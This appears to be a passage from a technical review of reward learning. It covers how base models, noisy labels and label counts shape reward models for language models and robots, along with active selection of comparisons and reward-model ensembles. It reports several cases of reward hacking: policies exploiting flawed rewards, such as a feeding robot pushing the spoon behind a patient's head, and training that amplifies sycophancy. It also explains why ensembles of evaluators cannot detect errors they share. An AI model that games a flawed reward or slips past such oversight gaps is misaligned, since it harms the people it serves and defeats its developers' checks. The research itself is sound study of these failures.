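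The first three rows broadly fit the formula for two learners with different guesses. Training on the labels moved each model's scores towards the other's. In the Skywork run, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The choice of dataset made little difference.

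In that run, the gap stopped narrowing somewhere between about 3,200 and 4,000 steps, out of a total of about 9,600. Christian and colleagues emphasise that it never closed. But each step used 16 pairs, so the models had seen all 77,000 pairs after about 4,800 steps, and the second half of training only repeated them. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about the effect of more new labels. The run with 106,000 pairs is better evidence, and there the gap mostly disappeared.

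The figure of 100,000 pairs also depends on how the team trained the models. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains small matrices added to them, with a learning rate of 0.00001. To give Gemma authoritarian values, they used a rate 20 times as high, and 360 examples repeated 50 times were enough. The two tasks are very different, but the comparison shows that k, the weight of the prior in the worked example, is partly the developer's choice. If training let a reward model move further from its base, the model might need fewer labels to lose the inherited difference.

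There are other reasons to treat 100,000 as a rough figure. The team tracked the gap with a single prompt and reported one run for each setting, so chance variation between runs could shift the threshold. The trained models also have only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Qwen is harder to explain. Its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with the others did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. In the simple formula, a gap between two learners with equal k can only shrink. Perhaps few preference pairs directly compare anything like "love" with "freedom", so the scores for these words change mainly as a side effect of learning from other pairs, and that side effect may differ between base models. If so, more labels of the same kind might never close the gap.

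The pair with more than 630,000 labels comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. An ordinary reward model discards the part of the base model that predicts text. Yang and colleagues kept it and trained the network to continue generating text while learning to score answers. This regularisation preserves more of the base model's internal representations, which may be why the gap remained after training on so many labels. Christian and colleagues had no unregularised pair with as much data, so they could not test this. The Gemma-based model also appears to be the one that put "love" first in the 2025 study. If so, the two findings are not independent.

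The regularisation also made reward models more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 400,000 training pairs, it raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test whose prompts and answers differ from the training data. With 40,000 pairs, the gain was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. Freezing the base model and training only a small scoring network gave the worst results, so the benefit came from preserving only part of what the base model had learned. A method that may leave more inherited bias in place can therefore reduce total error, as the poor guess did in the worked example. It seems to help most when labels are scarce.

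The Llama and Gemma runs are evidence for the first claim about cheaper feedback, because the base model had more influence when there were fewer labels. However, they measure a difference between models, not a share of error. The other two comparisons suggest that this influence can also remain large in datasets too big for most developers to afford to label by hand.

### Longer answers and larger datasets

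Reward models are rarely used to score one-word answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found similar themes, though they did this for only one of the Gemma-based models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) provides more useful evidence because it looked at full answers. Reward models ranked answers written by their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held when the analysis separated reward models by their training data. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured answers from Tulu models more strongly.

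Measurements from Fein and colleagues allow a comparison with far more labels. The reward models they tested include two with 8 billion parameters from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. Liu and colleagues trained the series on 26 million preference pairs, most of which no person had labelled. The tests Fein and colleagues used have correct answers, so we can also see which model is wrong.

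In the first test, a user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right. The second test measures whether a reward model favours high-confidence statements mainly on questions it gets right. The table adds a third reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, which was also built on Llama 3.1 but had different labels and training.

| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
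|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Llama | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, on Qwen | 23.7% | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute, on Llama | 58.3% | 0.27 |

The Qwen version was less sycophantic and the Llama version was better calibrated, so neither base model was better overall. Changing the base model altered sycophancy by 7 percentage points, while changing the labels and training altered it by more than 27. For calibration, the base model mattered about twice as much as the labels and training. Three models are too few for a general estimate, but they show that the relative effect of labels and base model depends on which error one measures.

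Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar persistence in trained policies. In one test scenario, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars. The model chooses which of eight options, such as "not amazing", that person would say. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind and to how the speaker comes across.

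The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The models changed most in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback increased the weight they gave to information, and HH-RLHF increased the weight they gave to kindness. But Qwen still focused more on information than Llama did with either dataset, and the two models did not converge.

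The exception was PPO, under which the balance between information and kindness that the speaker tries to project settled at a similar value in all four combinations of base model and dataset. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which its developers had trained on parts of both datasets, so these runs probably understate how much the choice of labels matters. The results may also understate the base model's influence, as Murthy and colleagues point out, because every model was first fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

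### Which model is wrong

The gap between Llama and Gemma shows that reward models inherit something from their base models, but it can't show that either one is wrong, because there is no correct answer to whether freedom is greater than love. The gap also doesn't include any bias that the two share, since it is zero whenever g₁ equals g₂, so swapping the base model would not reveal such a bias. Averaging an ensemble of reward models would not remove it either.

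Finding errors that reward models share requires an outside reference. Christian and colleagues (2025) used EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices about which of two items they rank higher, from a set of about 7,500. On average, two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, but a reward model and the volunteers agreed on only about 65% of pairs. For instance, the volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320.

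Some of this disagreement arises because the volunteers were not a representative sample and saw pictures of the items. The disagreement over "Black people" is more worrying. The volunteers placed the term at about 200, and the models placed it at about 6,600 on average. The researchers suspect that names of identity groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers of preference datasets. If so, this is a systematic label error that every base model would learn.

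In a related comparison, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined how well reward models match the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups poorly, and prompting them to adopt a particular group's perspective did not fully correct this.

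## Robots and simulated agents that learn rewards from few comparisons

Learned rewards are easier to check against an independent standard in robotics, because engineers who build a simulated task usually write its true reward function themselves. Researchers can hide this function from the learner, use it to generate preference labels, train a reward model on those labels, and then measure exactly how well the resulting policy does on the true reward. But the tasks and networks are small, and most of the labels come from a formula instead of a person.

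### The assumed person

The person or formula compares two trajectories, which are recordings of a robot's positions and movements over time. The learner gives each moment a reward, adds these up to a total R for the trajectory, and assumes that the choice follows a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher total reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare except when the totals are close.

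Nearly all methods that learn robot rewards from comparisons rely on this formula. It implies that the person notices everything that matters, gives every moment the same weight and has one fixed reward in mind. Someone who judges a recording mostly by how it ends doesn't weight every moment equally, and the learner may then credit the wrong movements. Simulated labels usually follow the formula, so experiments that use them leave out this source of error.

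### Reusing earlier tasks

A robot that starts from nothing needs a lot of comparisons. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm from 2021, took about 25,000 to learn to open a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, cut the number by a factor of 20 by pretraining the reward model on ten earlier tasks. They looked for starting weights ψ that minimise

Σ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

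where Dᵢ holds the labels from earlier task i, L is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is the size of a learning step. The term ψ − α∇L is what the weights become after one step of learning on that task, so the method finds a starting point from which a little learning goes a long way. On a new task, the reward model returns to ψ whenever new labels arrive and relearns from all of them. In the worked example, ψ would be the prior guess.

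The method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new simulated tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of labels. On a real robot arm, the method ended about 6 cm from a target position, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

Pretraining can also constrain the reward model too much. When people gave the labels, PEBBLE failed to learn to close a window but made some progress on closing a door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh cite this as an example of the problem, and they expect learning from scratch to work better on tasks very unlike the pretraining tasks.

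Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefO2O* that this approach still needs thousands of labels for each earlier task. Their method needs fewer labels for earlier tasks and no human labels for the new one. It converts each pair of trajectories into a point in a space that all the tasks share, matches new pairs with nearby old ones, and copies the old labels across, giving less weight to doubtful matches. They report that it equals or beats methods trained on human labels for the new task.

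Copying labels from earlier tasks works only if the related tasks share preferences, such as for efficient movement and a stable grip. If a new task doesn't share them, the copied labels will repeat the same mistake. As with AI feedback, the error would then be both an inductive bias from the earlier tasks and a systematic label error on the new one.

Another way to manage with few labels is to learn fewer parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used only 68 labels per task. Their reward models have more than 4,000 weights θ, but their method PreferenceEKF writes these as θ = Az + θ₀ and learns only the 200 parameters in z. The matrix A and the weights θ₀ come from brief training on the first eight labels. After each further label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking an uncertain quantity,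 updates the estimate of z.

The size of the update depends on the developer's assumptions about how uncertain the initial estimate is and how noisy the labels are. Trusting the labels too much made the model overfit after a few of them, and trusting them too little left it almost unchanged. These settings serve the same function as k in the worked example.

On 12 simulated tasks with roughly 5% to 15% wrong labels, PreferenceEKF learned the preferences faster than three of four rival methods and about as fast as the fourth. Yet all the reward models led to similar policies, which did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. So 68 labels can be enough, at least when policies learn from fixed recordings instead of trying out new behaviour, which limits how far they can exploit a flawed reward. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences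 well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers had different preferences, which breaks the assumption of one fixed reward.

### Accurate reward models, useless policies

A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still train a bad policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using error-free labels on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

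| Task | Test accuracy (largest set) | Success with 780 labels | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With the largest set, each reward model scored its own failed policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. In Reacher, for example, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

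The feeding task shows how this happens. Let y be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, so the distance part of the true reward is −|y|. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where y is positive and −|y| equals −y, so a reward model that learns −y ranks them correctly. But −y keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so they could not reveal the problem.

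In Reacher, the reward model relied on a distractor, a feature with no effect on the true reward. Fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the policy learned to spin the arm at speeds outside that data. Tien and colleagues call such reliance on accidental correlations causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates it to the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training and agents may learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

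More labels helped in Feeding, but hardly at all in the other two tasks. The label counts are misleading, however, because each set contained every possible pair from only 40, 120 or 324 trajectories. The largest set had 67 times as many labels as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories. All the trajectories came from one expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. With error-free labels, all 52,326 comparisons amount to a single ranking of 324 similar recordings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what the same number of labels would do if they covered more varied behaviour.

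In HalfCheetah, a running task whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the larger datasets did correct the reward model. In a preliminary test, adding trajectories from the current policy over 50 rounds did not fix the poor performance, even though this should fill the gaps in the data that matter.

Better inputs often helped more than extra labels. Removing the distractors greatly improved results on Reacher. It did not help on Feeding, because the true reward needs the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the spot sharply improved results on Itch Scratching. With the food information hidden in Feeding, the learned reward led to 4% success, while a policy trained on the true reward with the same inputs succeeded 99% of the time.

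These failures occurred even with perfect labels, and noisy labels made them worse. When simulated people mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, policies got much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, with zero meaning equivalent. The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on clean labels when compared on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies reached (0.164 against 0.130). Label noise can therefore also change which wrong pattern a learner picks, so its effects and those of inductive bias do not simply add up.

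### When the assumed person is wrong

Hong and colleagues studied such errors using demonstrations instead of comparisons. When actions are continuous, such as how far to push a joystick, a tiny error in the assumed model can make the inferred reward badly wrong for any set of demonstrations. In this worst case, the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible value.

The proof gives the person's behaviour a very narrow spike in probability at each recorded action. Each spike contains almost no total probability, so the real and assumed behaviour remain close. But it makes the recorded action vastly more likely, and the inferred reward depends on that likelihood.

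The smoothness condition that rules out these spikes is called strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. If this holds for both the real and the assumed behaviour,

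average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence is between the real and the assumed behaviour. The left side averages over possible data sets, which also rules out relying on one unlucky set.

Hong and colleagues found that error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the assumed model of human behavior improved. They tested this in a grid of squares with simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted or overestimated their control. They also tested it with ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of these players, the estimate of where the players wanted to land kept improving.

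These tests had only one unknown number to infer, and the theory assumes that the data identify a unique reward, which isn't true in the feeding task. A similar calculation for comparisons shows why. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the curvature that one pair contributes along a direction in the weights is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two trajectories' features along that direction, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. As long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, −y and −|y| are equal, so shifting weight from one to the other changes no prediction. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and the bound is infinite. Even with a perfect model of the person, the robot would need a few trajectories that pass behind the head to distinguish the two features.

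### Methods built for noisy labels

Random mistakes are easier to handle. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extends PEBBLE with a filter that compares each label with the reward model's prediction. The filter keeps labels to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability, reverses those with a probability below one in a thousand, and ignores the rest. Before any labels arrive, RIME also trains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring, which gives the filter a better start.

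With 30% of labels flipped, RIME raised the success rate from 22% to 80% at pressing a button and from 9% to 59% at hammering a nail. The button task used 20,000 labels and the nail task 80,000, so feedback was not scarce. The walking tasks used far fewer labels.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels and the flip rate separately. We can use their results to test the earlier formula, in which a set of labels flipped at rate e is only as useful as a clean set (1 − 2e)² times its size. In the table, N is 10,000 labels for the button task, 500 for the two-legged walker and 2,000 for the four-legged one. The walkers' results are scores, not percentages.

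| Labels | Flipped | Worth in clean labels | Button success | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 30% | 0.16N | 38.8% | 493 | 117 |
| 2N | 30% | 0.32N | 80.0% | 741 | 301 |
| N | 20% | 0.36N | 92.2% | 806 | 400 |
| N | 10% | 0.64N | 99.9% | 909 | 484 |
| 2N | 20% | 0.72N | 93.4% | 894 | 477 |

Performance follows the third column closely on all three tasks, apart from a small dip in the last row. The averages come from only five runs each and vary a lot, but the pattern suggests that random flips in these tasks have much the same effect as a shortage of labels.

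People's real labelling mistakes may differ from random flips. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot, trained with RIME, learned to do several backflips in a row. If the disagreements had been random flips, the 100 labels would have been about as useful as four correct ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. Probably the students' mistakes were mostly on pairs of similar quality, or some of their choices were reasonable judgements that the experts' reward function did not capture.

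RIME's filter also has a weakness that tests with randomly flipped labels cannot reveal. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model, the filter treats the label as wrong. If the model has already learned that moving the spoon backwards is always good, the filter may drop or even reverse a correct label that marks a spoon behind the head as worse. Filtering out noise can therefore preserve a wrong inductive bias.

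### Rewards from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are pretrained on images and text, can score a robot's behaviour from camera pictures and a written instruction. A new task then needs no human labels, but the models make mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave full marks when a robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there. The same model gave a robot that successfully opened a drawer two points out of five.

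Some developers try to screen out unreliable answers. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a check on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. *SPEAR* (2026) asks a vision-language model for preferences and selects pairs that the model can probably tell apart. Such screening helps when a model is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong.

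Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured how confident mistakes affect a policy. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. They then trained it with two learned visual rewards, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

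| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% with the simulator's record.

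Neither the success rate nor Robometer's overall accuracy would have shown a developer the problem. The success rate kept improving, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognise because they were clumsy attempts that achieved little. Robometer scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, but these made up only about one in six failures and so had little effect on its overall accuracy.

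Under the earlier formula for the ideal policy with a KL penalty, outcomes that score above their competitors become more common, which explains why both outcomes grew. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above the clumsy attempts, though it did not outscore success. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong block 20% of the time before training and 69% after, while the error rate did not rise in the other two.

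For the corrected images in the last row of the table, Luo and colleagues added an assumption instead of labels. They redrew each recording to return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. This correct inductive bias, supplied by hand, removed almost all of the extra failures.

### From control tasks to language models

Random noise matters most when the labels cover the behaviour that the policy ends up with but are too few to average out the flipped ones, so more labels help. Inductive bias matters most when the labels leave an important feature's effect on the reward unresolved. The number of labels can then be a poor guide to how well the policy will do. Reward learning failed on Reacher with both 780 and 52,326 labels, while Zhou and Biyik's policies did well with 68. Smaller sets tend to leave more unresolved, as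 Feeding and HalfCheetah show, which supports the first claim about cheaper feedback in those tasks. When a pretrained model supplies the reward, its systematic errors can dominate even if the initial policy already produces the behaviour that the model scores wrongly.

The mechanisms probably carry over to language models better than the numbers do. A reward model that always scores longer answers higher makes the same kind of mistake as one that always gives more reward for moving the spoon further back. But Tien and colleagues trained small reward networks from random weights. A language model's pretraining may already separate features that these networks confused, and developers usually use a KL penalty to keep the policy near a competent starting point. Tien and colleagues tried a version of that penalty and it made performance worse, though their policies had no competent starting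 point to preserve.

The drawer experiment is a closer parallel because it combines a large pretrained reward model with a policy that already has some skill. Luo and colleagues note that Shapira and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to explain how training amplifies sycophancy in language models and confirmed the predicted direction with best-of-n sampling.

Control policies and language reward models may differ more in how well they tolerate noise. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which 10% wrong labels badly damaged control policies, whereas flipping an extra 10% of labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's language reward models by less than one point. Part of that contrast comes from the different measures, since accuracy also stayed high in the control tasks even though the policies failed. But Aouad and colleagues measured quality after optimisation, with a third of their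 labels flipped, and still found only modest damage. Language reward models therefore do seem more robust to random mistakes, perhaps because pretraining leaves them less to learn from the labels.

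## Asking people only the most informative questions

A reward model learns very little from many comparisons, because the two answers are much the same or one is obviously better. Developers can need fewer labels if they ask people only about the comparisons it would learn most from. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report an unusually large reduction. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 labels, and it did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000.

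### One round of training

The conventional method, offline RLHF, collects every label on answers from the starting model, fits a reward model and only then trains the policy. The DeepMind team instead repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm picks two of the 16 answers and a rater chooses the better one.
3. The reward model takes one small training step on the 64 choices.
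4. The policy takes a small step towards answers that the updated reward model scores highly.

Raters therefore judge the kind of answer the policy currently writes. If the policy starts padding its answers, raters will see padded answers in the next questions. Offline RLHF never collects labels on these answers, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this gap causes over-optimisation.

Online training of this sort tends to improve the policy for a while and then ruin it. The team prevented this with an "affirmative nudge". When the policy trains on an answer, the size and direction of the change depend on the signal

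p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that this answer beats the other one, and ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.8 and ε is 0.05. The better answer gets a signal of +0.35 and the worse one −0.25, whereas without the nudge they would get +0.3 and −0.3. A plausible reason why this helps is that making one answer less likely makes others more likely, including bad ones that nobody has rated. The nudge keeps the upward push larger than the downward one. Lowering the learning rate, or going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results.

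### Choosing the pair

The reward model has a large backbone, copied from the Gemma model, that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Small networks called heads turn the embedding into scores. One main head supplies the scores that train the policy, and 100 others serve only to measure uncertainty. Each of the 100 combines a network with fixed random weights and a network that learns from the labels. The random parts make the heads disagree at first, and training makes them agree where the labels provide enough information. The extra networks add less than 5% to the model's size.

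Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, each of the 100 heads estimates the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair for which these estimates vary most. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The estimates varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Only a choice between the last two would give the reward model useful information.

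### The saving and the projection

The team measured success by win rate on 1,000 new prompts. Win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's. The tenfold saving compares the complete method with offline RLHF. A version that kept the online updates but picked pairs at random also did much better than offline RLHF, so choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

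Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. For each method they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. The training set had only 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times past its data. Under this formula, the saving can grow from about 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if b is a little over twice as large for the new method and stays so throughout. The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, which leaves no room for an error that more labels cannot remove.

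### What a simulated rater can reveal

In these experiments, a reward model simulated the human raters. It was built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and used that probability to pick one at random, so the labels were noisy. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy because the simulator's choices are more complex than the policy's behavior. They think this makes the results more likely to hold for people.

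The simulator that supplied the labels also calculated the win rates. If it overrates confident answers, its labels teach the policy to sound confident, which raises the policy's win rate. The results therefore cannot reveal the simulator's errors, and a method that learns its preferences faster will also learn its errors faster. The gold model of Gao and colleagues had the same limitation, but they were studying how a proxy departs from whatever is treated as the truth. The difference between the simulator and people matters more for a claim about saving human labels.

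The design can reveal some inductive bias. If Gemma's pretraining made the reward model favour answers that the simulator rates poorly, the win rate would fall. But a single average cannot show whether a low win rate comes from this bias, noise or too few labels. It also misses any bias that Gemma and Gemini share, as two models from the same company could.

### Errors that all the heads share

The design used by Asghari and colleagues suggests a further problem, which they did not test. All 100 heads work from the same embedding. If the backbone gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one identical embeddings, every head gives the two answers the same score and predicts an even split. The variance across the heads is then zero, so the algorithm picks another pair, even if a person would find the choice easy.

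The heads can also be confident in an error they share, for instance if they all learn that longer answers are better. The selection rule is then even less likely to choose a question about that error, because it measures variation in the heads' probabilities instead of their scores. When the heads' score gaps have a small spread s, their probabilities have a spread of about p(1 − p)s, where p is the predicted probability that one answer wins. That is 0.25s when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05s when p is 0.95. For a question to be selected at p = 0.95, the heads' score gaps would have to vary about five times as much as at p = 0.5.

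Two features of the design reduce the problem. The fixed random networks tend to keep the heads' predictions different on embeddings unlike any in the labelled data, and each new label also trains the backbone through the main head. New labels can therefore correct an inherited error by chance, but the method doesn't choose questions to find such errors. Asghari and colleagues suggest future work on modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model, which might help.

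Other selection rules have the same limitation. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) choose comparisons by how much each would reduce uncertainty in the reward model's last layer. They use the curvature formula from the feeding task, with embeddings in place of the trajectories' features, so a comparison between two answers with the same embedding contributes nothing.

### Separate pretraining helps, but only partly

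If a shared backbone hides errors, reward models with separate pretraining should disagree more. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, an early study of reward-model ensembles. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed.

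The resulting 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but their scores diverged under optimisation. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore exposed an overestimate of 0.25, and changing the pretraining seed exposed one of 0.53. A developer who compared only models with the same pretraining would have missed more than half of the larger overestimate.

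Averaging the scores of five reward models also worked better when their pretraining differed. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds.

Even separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average of five separately pretrained models, lists rose to about half of its answers. In the preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected answers. The labels therefore did not obviously favour lists, though they may have favoured something that goes with them, such as clear organisation. Summaries doubled in length after similar training, although the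 preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

The researchers' explanation is similar to Gao and colleagues', except that here all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They warn that epistemic neural networks, the kind of uncertainty model that Asghari and colleagues later used, may also miss these errors.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tried choosing questions by disagreement, using real human labels. Their algorithm picked 4,096 comparisons from about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had already judged. Picking the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most was no better than picking at random. In a separate test, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the models were too similar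 because all came from one pretrained model.

This result does not refute the newer one. Gleave and Irving could choose only among existing pairs, while Asghari and colleagues chose among fresh answers from an improving policy. The newer reward model is also about 20 times as large. Size may matter, since *RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods, found that a reward model's size and starting weights had the largest effect on performance.

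### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state the limit of disagreement mathematically. In the simplest version, each of J judges gives an answer its true quality, plus an error c that all the judges share, plus an error u of its own. If these errors are independent and each judge's own error has the same variance, then

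variance of the average judge's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

If the judges' individual errors and their shared error each have a variance of 1, averaging 100 judges cuts the contribution of the individual errors to 0.01 but leaves that of the shared error at 1. The expected disagreement among the judges is 0.99 whether the shared error is large or absent.

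Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the judges' scores could recover the shared error without further assumptions. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, those answers may really be one point better, or all the judges may be overrating them by one point. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence of quality can tell them apart. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result for training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. A large enough ensemble does as well as the true reward when errors are unbiased, but shared errors continue to distort the policy.

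In a test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers from a small language model. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10%, slightly better than single reward models achieved. The small model rarely solved these problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger language models.

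### Choosing questions for an AI judge

Developers can apply the same idea to AI feedback. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt. An ensemble of heads on one frozen backbone predicted each answer's quality, a selection rule picked two, and a language model judged them. The researchers then trained new models on the resulting pairs. The table shows the gains over the starting model, first on four general benchmarks after DPO and then on RewardBench 2 for a reward model.

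| How the rule picks a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large quality gap, from random draws (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model, assuming the large one is better | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

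The two rules that select for a quality gap gave better DPO results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a full dataset without active selection. These figures include only judgements, and having 30 models answer every prompt also takes a lot of compute.

The rule closest to that of Asghari and colleagues, which picks the most uncertain pair, did worse than random selection after DPO. For reward models, it did about as well as random selection, since Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant. DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, so it may benefit more from pairs with a clear contrast than from uncertain ones. Asghari and colleagues used their labels to train a reward model, which then supplied its own contrasts for training the policy.

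In the last row of the table, an assumption replaced every label, so nobody judged any answers. The resulting policies did at least as well as those trained with the best selection rules, but the reward models were the worst. Most of the policies' advantage after DPO came from AlpacaEval 2, which is graded by a language model, so part of it may reflect that model's biases.

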